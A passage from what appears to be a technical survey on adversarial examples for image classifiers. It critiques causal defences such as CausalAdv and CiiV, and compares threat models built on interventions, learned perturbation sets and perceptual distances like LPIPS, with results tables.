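All six attacks failed by a wide margin, with a difference of 1.1 points even for AdvPP, the least noticeable. This contradicts earlier claims that people overlook such changes. It is also a reason for caution about similar claims, such as the one in *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) that large perturbations guided by perceptual similarity are invisible. Automated measures were no substitute for human judgment, because together they ranked Natural Color Fool best, although participants noticed it most.

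Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success is unrelated to how noticeable it is. In their table, though, the attacks that fooled the network more often tended to have a larger gap between the ratings of real and altered images. Six attacks are too few to establish whether the two are related. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a norm-robust target may force an attacker to make more obvious changes than an ordinary network would.

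As in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment, participants judged only whether a picture looked altered, so the ratings do not test the first condition. In one of the study's examples, Natural Color Fool gives a picture from the ImageNet class "green lizard" an unrealistic red colour, and people might no longer choose that label. ACA's images "only vaguely resemble" the originals and often show the main object in an abstract way, so some may no longer fit their label. The success rates in the table are therefore upper limits on how often each attack kept the content and still fooled the network.

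## How causal accounts of adversarial examples use the norm ball

Changes of colour, background and viewpoint are the clearest examples of a change of style, and most such changes lie far outside the usual norm balls. But causal accounts of adversarial examples still attribute failures inside those balls to style. CausalAdv develops this idea in the most detail. Zhang and colleagues based its causal graph on general knowledge of how images and attacks arise, because methods that infer a graph from data work poorly on inputs as large as images.

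### The graph in CausalAdv

Content C and style S cause the natural image X, and only content causes the label Y. An attack adds a perturbation E and a perturbed image X̃. To design E, the attacker uses the image, its label and the network's parameters θ, so all three have arrows to E:

C → X ← S,  C → Y,  (X, Y, θ) → E,  X → X̃ ← E.

Removing an arrow gives another kind of attack. Without the arrow from θ, the attacker has no access to the network's parameters, and without the arrow from X, the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image.

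The rule that produces the perturbation is E := M(X, Y, θ, U), where U stands for chance, such as an attack's random starting point. A hard intervention that sets E to zero, written do(E = 0), gives the natural data. An attack is a soft intervention, which replaces M with a rule that still depends on the image, the label and the network. The adversarial rule picks

E_adv = the E′ in B that maximises loss(h(X + E′; θ), Y),

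where h is the network and B is the set of allowed perturbations. In the experiments B is an ℓ∞ ball, so this is where the norm enters the causal account.

### How style is supposed to cause the failures

Style and label are independent in this graph, but they can become dependent once the image is known. In an invented example, an image is a single number, x = c + s, where content c and style s are each −1 or +1 with equal probability and the label is c. Knowing only that s = +1 doesn't help predict c, but if x = 0 is also known, c must be −1.

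Zhang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and argue that networks learn it. They split the probability of each label by style:

P(Y | X) = Σ_s P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s).

The same formula holds for perturbed images, with X̃ in place of X. An attack could therefore change how likely each style is given the image, or how the label depends on style given the image. Giving a cat the texture of an elephant would change how likely each style is. Zhang and colleagues rule out such drastic changes because they "will hardly appear" when perturbations must be imperceptible, and in a footnote they equate imperceptible attacks with norm-bounded ones. They conclude that attackers exploit the link between label and style, and that adversarial vulnerability comes from networks' excessive focus on that link.

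The single-number example shows how an attacker can change that link without changing any style. Suppose the budget is 2.

| Content (label) | Style | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

In the clean data, an image of 0 with style +1 always has the label −1. After the attack it always has the label +1, although the content and style in each row are the same as before.

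The graph supports less of the argument than it seems to. Style helps predict the label only when the content is unclear from the image. The content is already clear in the images 2 and −2, so their style adds no information about the label. The same is true of a clear photograph of a cat, yet networks fail on clear photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a network could do well on its training data by using the link between style and label, even if it ignored the content. In their graph, though, style is independent of content, so style alone predicts the label no better than chance. For the suggestion to hold, style and content would have to be linked, for example because content influences style or because the 8s in a dataset happen to contain more ink than other digits.

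### The training objective

CausalAdv tries to make the label depend on image and style in the same way for natural and perturbed images. After several approximations, training minimises

L(h(X + E_adv), Y) + γ L(h(X), Y) + λ [ L(g(s(X + E_adv)), Y) + β L(g(s(X)), Y) ],

where L is the cross-entropy loss and g is a second classifier, which predicts the label from an estimate s(·) of the style. With γ = 0 and λ = 0, only the first term remains, and this is standard adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues also derive a second version by keeping γ above zero and replacing Y in the first term with the network's own prediction. With λ = 0, that version becomes TRADES, a widely used method that encourages a network to give matching predictions on clean and attacked images. Everything specific to the causal account is therefore in the terms multiplied by λ.

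Zhang and colleagues estimate style from the features in the network's last layer. They treat the combinations of features that produce the class scores as content, and combinations at right angles to these, with some random noise added, as style. The two parts are statistically independent if the features follow a normal distribution. But a combination of features can be independent of the class scores without corresponding to colour, texture or anything else people would call style.

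CausalAdv's λ terms reward the style part for predicting the label on both clean and attacked images. This keeps the link between style and label and is meant to make it stable under attack, so better robustness after CausalAdv training wouldn't show that a network has stopped relying on style. Jacobsen and colleagues instead trained their reversible networks to remove label information from the part of the output that the classifier ignores.

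### Results, and a later test that disagrees

The main attack in the experiments is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times and returns the image to the ball whenever it leaves. The table gives accuracies for the best saved version of each network.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD at 0.3 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 |
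|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 99.48% | 95.75% | 83.56% | 51.92% |
| The same, with the style terms | 99.53% | 96.37% | 80.42% | 54.44% |
| TRADES | 99.39% | 96.55% | 81.39% | 53.64% |
| The same, with the style terms | 99.49% | 96.72% | 81.22% | 54.55% |

The largest gain was 2.5 points, on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on clean images fell by about three points. With a larger network, the style terms raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.58% to 51.56% for standard adversarial training, and from 52.46% to 54.09% for TRADES. These gains are now mainly of historical interest, since the best accuracy under AutoAttack had reached 73.71% by 2024.

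A different team, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), reported much lower scores for CausalAdv in *CausalDiff*. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the standard version scored 24.36% and the TRADES version 8.76%. They probably did not test the same networks, since their standard version classified only 70.22% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.24% for the larger network in the original paper. The two CausalAdv networks also scored 48.6% and 75.6% against StAdv, an attack that warps images, while other ℓ∞-trained networks in the comparison scored between 3% and 5%. The disagreement leaves the size of CausalAdv's benefit uncertain.

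### Confounders and "poisoning"

In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) attribute adversarial vulnerability to a confounder, a common cause of the image and the label. Their example is a digit classifier that counts vertical edges because 1s tend to have many of them. An attacker can fool it by adding a few edges, which is easier than redrawing the digit.

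They distinguish P(Y | X = x), which includes the confounder's influence, from P(Y | do(X = x)), which covers only the effect of the image itself. An attack with perturbation δ tries to maximise

P(ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(ŷ | do(X = x + δ)),

where ŷ is a wrong label, on the condition that the second probability stays as it was for x. A perturbation that broke this condition would be "poisoning", which they put outside their scope, citing the study by Tramèr and colleagues at that very point. They therefore recognise that a perturbation can change the label, and exclude the case by definition.

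The CiiV defence shows a network several copies of each image, each through a mask that keeps many pixels near one centre and few elsewhere, loosely imitating the eye. It penalises features that do not grow in proportion to the visible share of the image. This penalty is meant to fall on small local patterns rather than on an object's overall structure.

To see what attacks change, they built a dataset of triangles, squares and circles with small coloured blocks scattered around them. Each block in a triangle image has an 80% chance of being blue, while blocks in square images are mostly green and those in circle images mostly red. The colours therefore predict the class, although the shape defines it. They then attacked two networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 128/255, chosen so that every attack would succeed.

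Against an ordinary network, the attack mainly recoloured the blocks and barely changed their shapes, but against the CiiV network it changed the shapes and left the overall colours much the same. Tang and colleagues conclude that CiiV makes the network use shape, and the pictures support this.

The pictures also reveal a problem for the definition, because the norm-bounded attack on a network that uses content made the kind of change that the definition excludes. If a triangle really became a circle, the network was right to change its answer, but robust accuracy counts this as a failure. People did not label the altered shapes, so it is unknown how often this happened. The budget is also large enough to turn any image a uniform grey, so some of the shapes may no longer belong to any class.

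Tang and colleagues accept that large norm balls include perturbations that change content. They raised the budget on CIFAR-10 to 96/255 and argued that no valid defence should work at that size, since the attacker can erase every causal feature. At the usual budget of 8/255, they assume that perturbations leave content unchanged.

They also exclude some large changes unrelated to the object. A network may use a keyboard to recognise a monitor because the two often appear together, but an attacker "is obviously not allowed" to add or remove the keyboard. The account therefore covers only fragile local patterns, a much narrower group than all the features that don't determine the label.

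### Later causal defences

More recent causal defences have kept the norm ball, though they differ in how they describe what an attacker changes.

In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) simply assume that style consists of non-robust features and content consists of robust ones. Overly robust features, such as the amount of ink in a digit, are counterexamples.

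*CausalDiff* divides the causes of an image into those that also cause its label and those that don't, and treats perturbations as part of the second group. A diffusion model learns to rebuild images from both groups, while training penalizes information shared between the groups. To classify an attacked image, the method removes noise, searches for the causes that best reproduce the cleaned image, and uses only the label-causing ones. It scored 83.01% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Noise removal followed by an ordinary classifier already scored 74.61%, which means much of the robustness doesn't depend on separating the causes. Both scores correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, which suggests a small test sample.

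*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) treats the perturbation as a separate variable. The perturbation, the label and all other factors jointly cause the input. For simplicity, the paper leaves out cases in which the other factors influence the label.

*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker perturb the causal factors themselves, the reverse of CausalAdv. Its method, GLEAN, estimates these factors by looking for features whose relation to the label is the same across several datasets. It then adds random noise to the factors many times, and if the model predicts one label much more often than any other, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same within some ℓ2 radius. But these factors are supposed to determine the label, so a large enough change in them *should* change the prediction, and the certificate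 doesn't measure whether an unchanged prediction is still correct.

*Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (2023) treats the perturbation like a medical treatment and the network's prediction as the outcome, then estimates the effect of the perturbation on the prediction. The estimate is large wherever a small change in the input changes the prediction a lot. The method doesn't use the notion of style, so it doesn't have to assume that perturbations come from style, but it also doesn't distinguish a mistaken change of prediction from a correct one.

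*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these defences, which separates foreground from background. The paper still defines an attack as "visually imperceptible noise" within an ℓp ball. The table compares the defences that divide an image's features or causes into groups.

| Defence | What should determine the answer | What an attacker exploits or changes | Perturbations |
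|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Content | The link between label and style | ℓ∞ |
| CiiV (Tang and colleagues) | Overall structure, such as shape | Fragile local patterns | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
| CausalIB (Hua and colleagues) | Robust features | Background, viewpoint and colour | Standard gradient attacks |
| GLEAN (Qiao and colleagues) | Causal factors | The causal factors themselves | ℓ2, with a certificate |
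| CausalDiff | Label-causing factors | All other factors | ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and fog |
| HICAT (Luo and colleagues) | Foreground and helpful background | Misleading background | ℓ∞ |

### A perturbation that changes the label

The following four objections to CausalAdv are inferences from its graph and from the human studies of digits and photographs, not published findings about the method.

No chain of arrows in the graph leads from the perturbation E to the label Y, so the label stays the same whatever the attacker does to E. When changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, the label in the graph is still 3. Adding an arrow from E to Y would not fix this, because there is already an arrow from Y to E, and a graph of this kind cannot contain loops.

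The graph is correct if Y is the digit the writer meant, because no later change to the image can alter that. But a classifier receives only the perturbed image, and if a 3 has been perturbed to look exactly like an ordinary 5, neither a person nor a network can recover the intended 3.

Zhang and colleagues make the problem worse by also assuming that natural and perturbed images cover the same set of possible images, on the grounds that perturbations are usually bounded. This assumption holds in the single-number example, where the attack produces an image with the value 2 and the label −1. In the clean data, 2 always means +1, so anyone who had learned from that data would answer +1, which would be scored as an error. More generally, suppose a perturbed image is also a possible natural image, and natural images like it have one clear label. If the attack gives it a different label, that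 label no longer fits what the picture shows.

Most adversarial examples, by contrast, fall outside the set of natural images, as happens when the third pixel is changed in the three-pixel toy example. The natural data do not define P(Y | X) for such an image, so there is no natural distribution to compare with the attacked one.

A better graph would include a second label, Ỹ, for what people see in the perturbed image, with an arrow from X̃ to Ỹ. An attack would preserve the label whenever Ỹ = Y, and researchers could test how often this holds in a given ball. Tang and colleagues' graph already has an arrow from image to label, so it can represent perturbations that change the label, although they later exclude such perturbations.

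### When people and networks disagree about content

CausalAdv attributes adversarial perturbations to style. Zhang and colleagues argue that if an attacker changed the factors that matter for the task, both humans and networks would change their decisions. Adversarial perturbations don't affect human decisions, so they must come from the remaining factors.

Invariance-based adversarial examples contradict the claim about networks. On MNIST, people noticed the change of content, but adversarially trained networks often predicted the same label as before.

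Part of the argument holds. If people still give the same answer after a perturbation, it is fair to assume that the content is the same, whatever the network does. An ordinary network that fails on a photograph after a change of 1/255 is almost certainly responding to something other than content. But it doesn't follow that *every* perturbation in the ball comes from style.

The premise even implies the opposite for some attacks. In the deceptive CIFAR-10 images of Bartoldson and colleagues, the network and most of the judges switched to the same new class. By Zhang and colleagues' reasoning, this indicates a change of content, and it happened at 8/255, the budget they used in their own CIFAR-10 experiments.

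### The radius on MNIST

CausalAdv's MNIST experiments use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Within that budget, one researcher had changed 26% of a set of digits into different digits by hand. If those digits are typical, a classifier that always agrees with people can score at most about 74%, but the CausalAdv networks scored more than 96%.

PGD can miss successful attacks, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. But if it were 96%, at least 22% of test digits would have an altered version within the ball that people read as a new digit and the network still classifies as the original. The 0.6-point gain over standard adversarial training is therefore hard to interpret, because the network could be ignoring more noise or a few more changes of digit. Tramèr and colleagues published their altered digits with the human labels, and CausalAdv's code is public, so testing directly which explanation is right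 would be fairly easy.

This objection is much weaker for CIFAR-10. The deceptive images made up about 2.8% of the test set for a very robust network, and probably less for weaker ones. CausalAdv's networks failed on roughly 45% of images under PGD, so most of those failures must be genuine.

### What a high score leaves open

A network can have high robust accuracy without using content if it relies on an overly robust feature instead. A causal account needs evidence that a defence makes a network rely on content, and several studies suggest that norm robustness alone doesn't provide it.

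Luo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from 50 photographs of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell for many classes, but for others it hardly changed or even rose. They conclude that even robust models rely on context, which helps with some classes and misleads with others. They also examined a form of adversarial training that perturbs images to make the network *more* confident in the right class and uses the results as targets. Stronger perturbations moved the network's attention from the object to the background. Attention maps are only indirect evidence, but the background-removal test measures the effect on the models' answers.

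Qiao and colleagues give an example with a certified defence, which guarantees that its answer stays the same within some ℓ2 radius of the input. They use a version of MNIST in which the classifier must separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits' colour, red or green, usually indicates the group in the training data, but this relation is reversed in the test data.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Average certified radius |
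|---|---|---|
| MNIST without colours | 72.03% | 0.37 |
| Coloured MNIST, relation reversed | 21.01% | 0.07 |

Wrong answers count as a radius of zero, and they account for most of the drop in average radius. If both columns describe the same classifier, the average radius among correct answers fell from about 0.51 to 0.33. A guarantee against small pixel changes did not protect the classifier when colour stopped indicating the right group.

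The same pattern appears in larger models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, with a version trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The robust version did worse in most cases on natural variations in classification, segmentation and answering questions about pictures. But Wang and colleagues found conditions under which training with small norm-bounded perturbations reduced reliance on spurious features. Robust accuracy doesn't show whether the training has helped or hurt a model.

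Hua and colleagues come closest to naming the missing test when they suggest that attackers fool networks by manipulating backgrounds, viewing angles and colours, but they test their defence with standard gradient attacks, which add small changes to pixel values. The CausalDiff team tested a wider range of changes, including warped images and traffic signs in artificial fog. In their comparison, an adversarially trained network scored 70.90% under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.93% against warping, while CausalDiff scored 83.01% and 89.84%. These results are better evidence for a causal defence than an ℓ∞ score alone, but the tests leave out new backgrounds and large colour changes.

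### Keeping the radius below ε\*(x)

A supporter of CausalAdv could keep its graph and restrict the ball to a radius smaller than the distance needed to change the class. No perturbation in the ball would then change the label, so the missing arrow would not cause a problem and robust error would include only real mistakes.

That radius is hard to find because nobody can check every image in a ball. A radius at which people cannot tell the images apart would be safe, but for photographs it may be well below the usual 4/255.

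Tramèr and colleagues point out that some CIFAR-10 defences aim for robustness at a radius of 32/255, which is large enough for perturbations to blend one class into another. They also warn that training even at small radii can make networks insensitive to changes of content.

CausalDiff uses an artificial dataset in which a known formula produces both the inputs and the labels, so one could calculate exactly where labels change. Its causal model kept at least 71.8% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 6.4. Comparing that budget with ε\*(x) would show how much of this robust accuracy is desirable.

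### Using the ball as a probe

Another option is to use the norm ball to detect one kind of reliance on style rather than to define style. If a tiny perturbation changes a network's answer but people still see the same object, the network depends on something it should ignore, like the third pixel in the toy example.

This leaves nearly all the experimental work on ordinary networks intact, including the failures that CausalAdv set out to explain. It also doesn't require claiming that the norm ball contains every change of style, or only changes of style.

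The drawback is that only failures are informative. A network that passes may rely on content, or on a style feature too large for the attacker to disturb. CausalAdv's general conclusion about the origin of adversarial vulnerability would apply only to small perturbations that people ignore. A higher score would no longer count as evidence of causal reasoning without other tests, such as swapping backgrounds or checking whether the network's prediction changes when the digit does. Even a failure is informative only if the correct label has stayed the same, so at larger perturbation budgets someone still has to look at the images.

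### Excluding changes of content

Tang and colleagues treat a perturbation that changes the label as an intervention on content, which by definition is not an adversarial attack. This leaves the theory with no counterexamples within its scope and preserves the ordinary meaning of "adversarial example", an input that fools a model but not a person.

The exclusion also makes the main claim harder to test. If an attack must leave content unchanged, then by definition it works through something other than content. The claim that this other factor is a confounder or a style variable still needs evidence, and the dataset of shapes and colours provides some for a simple case. Excluding invariance-based examples doesn't make them harmless, because a network that classifies a 5 as a 3 is wrong whether or not the error counts as adversarial.

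In practice, the attack algorithm doesn't enforce the exclusion. PGD searches the whole ball for a higher loss and keeps whatever it finds, as the altered shapes showed. People can remove the invalid images from a benchmark afterwards, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, but each new network requires another round of labelling. Invalid images are harder to remove from adversarial training, because it typically creates a new attack on every training image in each pass through the data and trains on the result with the original label before anyone could check it.

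## Threat models defined by interventions or perceptual distance

Checking attacked images by hand is slow, so several groups have instead changed what the attacker is allowed to do. Some let the attacker alter the causes of an image and then regenerate it. Others still limit the attacker to a ball around the original image, but measure its radius with a distance meant to match human vision.

### Interventions on causes that people can manipulate

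Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, define a valid attack by the cause it changes, whatever its size. In their graph, three causes produce the image X:

Y → X, Z → X and M → X.

Y is the label. M represents anything an attacker can manipulate artificially, such as a digit's position or rotation. Z represents the remaining causes of the image, such as handwriting, which the attacker cannot change. A valid attack sets M without changing Y or Z. Moving a digit far across the image is therefore a valid attack, although it falls outside any usual norm ball. CausalAdv would count both Z and M as style.

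The deep CAMA model learns a generator that turns values of Y, Z and M into an image. Training fixes M at zero for clean images. If the data also include manipulated images, the model infers M for those, so researchers only have to mark which images are clean. To classify a new image, the model estimates M, samples values of Z for each possible label, and picks the label that explains the image best.

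The model can also adapt after training. An intervention on M leaves the effects of Y and Z on the image unchanged, so fine-tuning updates only the parts of the network that handle M, using unlabeled test images. For vertically shifted digits, 1% of the shifted test images was enough.

On MNIST, an ordinary network trained with vertical shifts did worse on horizontal shifts than one trained on clean digits alone. Deep CAMA avoided this problem. When trained only on clean digits, it did slightly better than an ordinary network on shifted digits, and it did much better after fine-tuning on the same kind of shift.

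It also withstood gradient attacks better than an ordinary network, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy on attacked MNIST digits by another 20 to 40 points. But the theory doesn't clearly cover these attacks. Zhang, Zhang and Li first describe them as interventions on M, then concede that they may change the true label and that the model's design excludes them. The gain from fine-tuning may also be overstated, because the team fine-tuned on all the attacked images together and appears to have computed the attacks beforehand, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the fine-tuned model.

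The method is much weaker on photographs. Generative classifiers of this type classify less than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the team used only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA classified 88.85% of the clean images correctly, against 95.60% for an ordinary network. It was more robust to gradient attacks than the ordinary network, but fine-tuning usually added only 5 to 8 points and did not help against the strongest attack.

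The method also needs the right graph. In tests on synthetic tabular data, the team deliberately misplaced some effects of the label in the graph. Deep CAMA still beat an ordinary network when few were misplaced, but its advantage shrank as the number grew.

### Counterfactual attacks

Changing one cause often changes other things. If a loan applicant's income rises, the ratio of debt to income falls, so an attack that alters only the income produces an impossible applicant. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) builds attacks that include these consequences.

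They begin with a linear example. With every coefficient set to 1, it becomes

y = x₁ + noise, and x₂ = y + x₃ + noise.

If all the variables and noise terms have the same spread, the best linear prediction of y is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. If an attacker raises x₂, an effect of y, by 2, the prediction rises by 1 although y is unchanged. If the attacker raises x₃ by 2 and lets x₂ rise with it, the two contributions cancel, so the prediction stays the same. A model that used only x₁, the cause of y, would resist both attacks, but its average squared error on ordinary data would be twice as large.

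Cai and colleagues prove a similar result for general models and conclude that attackers should target the effects of the label. Their method, CADE, has three steps:

1. Work out the noise values that would produce the original example.
2. Set the chosen variables to new values, guided by the gradient of the target network's loss.
3. Recompute everything that depends on those variables, keeping the noise values.

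For pictures, an encoder first recovers the latent variables, and a decoder turns the altered ones back into an image.

CADE was tested on artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, where the network had to identify the pendulum's angle, and on photographs of faces, where it had to decide whether the person was young. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Except in the last row, the attacks were built against an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on both that network and an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

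| Attack | Pendulum, ordinary | Pendulum, robust | Faces, ordinary | Faces, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Colour shift | 100% | 37.2% | 77.0% | 24.1% |
| CADE | 99.4% | 98.6% | 75.8% | 47.0% |
| CADE with random values | 87.6% | 87.3% | 25.9% | 25.8% |

On the pendulum pictures, the robust network was almost as vulnerable to CADE as the ordinary one. On faces, CADE's success rate fell from 75.8% to 47.0%, still far above PGD's 0.5%. However, some of CADE's successes may come from flaws in the generated pictures. According to the theory, moving only the light, with the shadow following correctly, should do little harm, yet it fooled the ordinary network 75.3% of the time. Cai and colleagues suggest that these flaws are part of the reason.

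CADE keeps the label fixed inside the causal model, but no one tested whether people would still give the same label. This is a minor concern for the pendulum pictures, because the pendulum stays visible. It is a greater concern for age, because people judge age from hair and other features that an intervention may alter. The method also requires a known causal graph, and the graph for faces was incomplete.

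### Perturbation sets learned from examples

Some changes are easy to photograph but hard to describe with a formula or a causal graph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collect pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, and train a generator g to reproduce the alteration. The attacker may then use any image in

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

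where z is a latent code that controls the alteration. This set is still a ball, but in the space of codes. Standard attacks and defences therefore work on it with little change, because the attacker can follow the gradient with respect to z.

One perturbation set was learned by training a generator on CIFAR-10 images with 12 corruptions, including fog and blur. Half of the generator's codes for the corrupted images lie within radius 3.9, and three quarters lie within 10.2. The table compares networks with and without this learned set.

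| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 89.7% | 71.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The last network had an advantage in the worst-case columns because the same generator produced both its training images and the test attacks. But it also scored 89.9% on three corruptions absent from training, compared with 85.0% for the network trained directly on corrupted images.

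A second generator learned changes of lighting from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task here was to identify materials in the picture. At the largest radius, worst-case accuracy was 35.4% with adversarial training and 27.1% with training on the photographs themselves. On ordinary changes of lighting, adversarial training reached 41.7% and training on the photographs 45.2%.

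Wong and Kolter also certify a network by adding random noise to the codes. The guarantee covers every image the generator makes from codes within some radius, but a real foggy photograph may not be among them. They therefore measure how close the generator can get to real altered images. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the average error is 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error is about 18/255, more than twice the usual ℓ∞ budget.

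Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also trains networks on the output of learned "models of natural variation". His method translates images from one dataset into the style of another, so it does not need matched pairs. He tests whether a model of variation learned on one dataset works on others, and a later chapter develops ways to verify networks against such shifts. Unpaired data is easier to collect, but it provides no direct evidence about what should stay the same. If the two datasets differ in content as well as style, the translation may change both.

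### Distances that follow a causal graph

A perturbation ball can also be defined on the unexplained causes of an example. In an invented case, a bank records each person's income and savings, and savings equal twice the income plus a personal amount U. The distance between two records is the larger of the absolute changes in income and in U. Raising income by 1 and savings by 2 leaves U unchanged, so the distance is 1. Raising income by 1 while savings stay the same requires U to fall by 2, so the distance is 2. The ℓ∞ norm on income and savings would reverse this order, giving distances of 2 and 1.

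*Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) uses a distance of this type for decisions about people. It also sets the distance between values of a sensitive attribute, such as race, to zero. The allowed set around a person then includes a version of that person for each value of the attribute, with the attribute's effects on other variables included, plus small changes around each version. The paper's training method, CAPIFY, checks each value of the attribute and uses the gradient to approximate the worst small change.

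On Adult, a census dataset, some change within the allowed set altered an ordinary network's decision for 21% of people. CAPIFY reduced this to 7%, while accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer failures involving the sensitive attribute. Failures caused by small changes to the other variables stayed about the same (4% before, 5% after). The method offers no guarantee for the trained classifier, and it needs a correct causal model.

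It also trains on every person in the set, giving each the original label. For the sensitive attribute, this deliberately requires equal treatment. For income, it assumes that the original label stays correct, but a large enough change in income may alter whether someone can repay a loan.

Visentin and Cheridito (2025), in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, define a distance between data distributions. The usual Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their version allows only matchings between points that respect the causal graph G.

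In one of their examples, X is −ε or +ε with equal probability, and Y is the sign of X. Y can be predicted perfectly from X, however small ε is. If ε is exactly 0 and Y is still −1 or +1, X gives no information about Y, and the best prediction has a mean squared error of 1. The usual distance between these two distributions is only ε. The causal version requires matching the values of X without using Y, so the values of Y disagree half the time and the distance stays close to 1. A tiny difference in the input determines the answer here, as it does when a few pixels turn a 3 into a 5.

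Visentin and Cheridito also prove that the best predictor using only the target's direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error under a wide class of interventions. These interventions must leave the rule that produces the target unchanged and keep the target's causes within the range seen in the original data. In simulations, an ordinary predictor did better under weak interventions because it used more information. As the interventions became stronger, its worst-case error grew quickly, although its median error changed little.

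These results require a known graph with measured variables. In a photograph, only the pixels are measured, not the causes of the label.

### Balls measured by a network's responses

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limit the attacker with LPIPS, the measure that Addepalli and colleagues used for part of their training:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) lists the rescaled activations from several layers of a network. The aim is to include every change that people cannot notice. A visible sticker or a strong recolouring is outside the ball even if the object stays the same.

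This ball has a complicated shape in pixel space, so the worst case is harder to find. The team's strongest attack maximises

loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

and adjusts the penalty λ until the image falls within the limit. They also use a faster version for adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The "all five" column counts only images that survived ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG-based, warping and recolouring attacks.

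| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Training with LPIPS transferred to all five attacks, none of which the network had seen. On CIFAR-10, it also did better against the combined attacks than training on those attacks directly, though it reduced accuracy on clean images. But the LPIPS-trained network is far from robust in its own threat model, since it classified only 2.4% of images correctly under an attack within the LPIPS limit.

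Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS distance against about 14,000 human judgements. Participants saw an original and an attacked image for one second each, with a short blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. Across the attacks, average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often participants noticed a difference. Even an untrained network gave a better measure than the ℓ2 norm.

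This result concerns averages for each type of attack, so individual images may fit less well. However, the behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* found that human perception did not fit any of the pixel norms, structural similarity, distances between network features, or a measure of how far pixel values must move. Both findings can be true, because a measure may rank attacks correctly on average and still assign different distances to equally noticeable changes.

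Unlike those two studies, Sharif and colleagues asked people what they saw in the pictures. People misread far fewer attacked images when structural similarity (SSIM) to the original stayed high, so requiring high SSIM would exclude many confusing images. But people still misread high-SSIM images more often than the originals, so high SSIM did not guarantee that they would see the original label.

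### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, which an attacker can also target. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) started with sets containing a reference image and two distorted versions of it. They kept the 12,227 sets in which every person asked had chosen the same version as closer to the reference. They then added a faint perturbation to that version until the measure ranked it as the more distant one.

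Every measure tested, including LPIPS and older formulas, was vulnerable to such attacks. In one example, an attack on LPIPS succeeded with an RMS change of about 2/255. Warping attacks built against LPIPS also worked on other measures, and adding a small ℓ∞ perturbation made them stronger.

These attacks increase the LPIPS distance between two similar images, so an LPIPS ball can leave out changes that people would not notice. The opposite error is worse for label preservation, because if two images that look different have a small distance, the ball could include a change of content. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues showed that this can happen at a single layer by giving one image almost the same representation as an unrelated one. LPIPS compares several layers, including early ones that respond to local detail, which should make such matches harder to produce.

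Several teams have tried to make these measures more stable. Ghildyal and Liu describe E-LPIPS, which averages the distance over many randomly transformed copies of the images, and their earlier version of LPIPS, which tolerates small shifts. Most of this work deals with geometric distortions, not deliberate attacks. Other researchers have used SSIM and LPIPS to limit how much an attack can change an image when testing programs that rate image quality, so errors in the measures affect those tests too.

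### What each option gives up

The table compares the proposals with the pixel ball.

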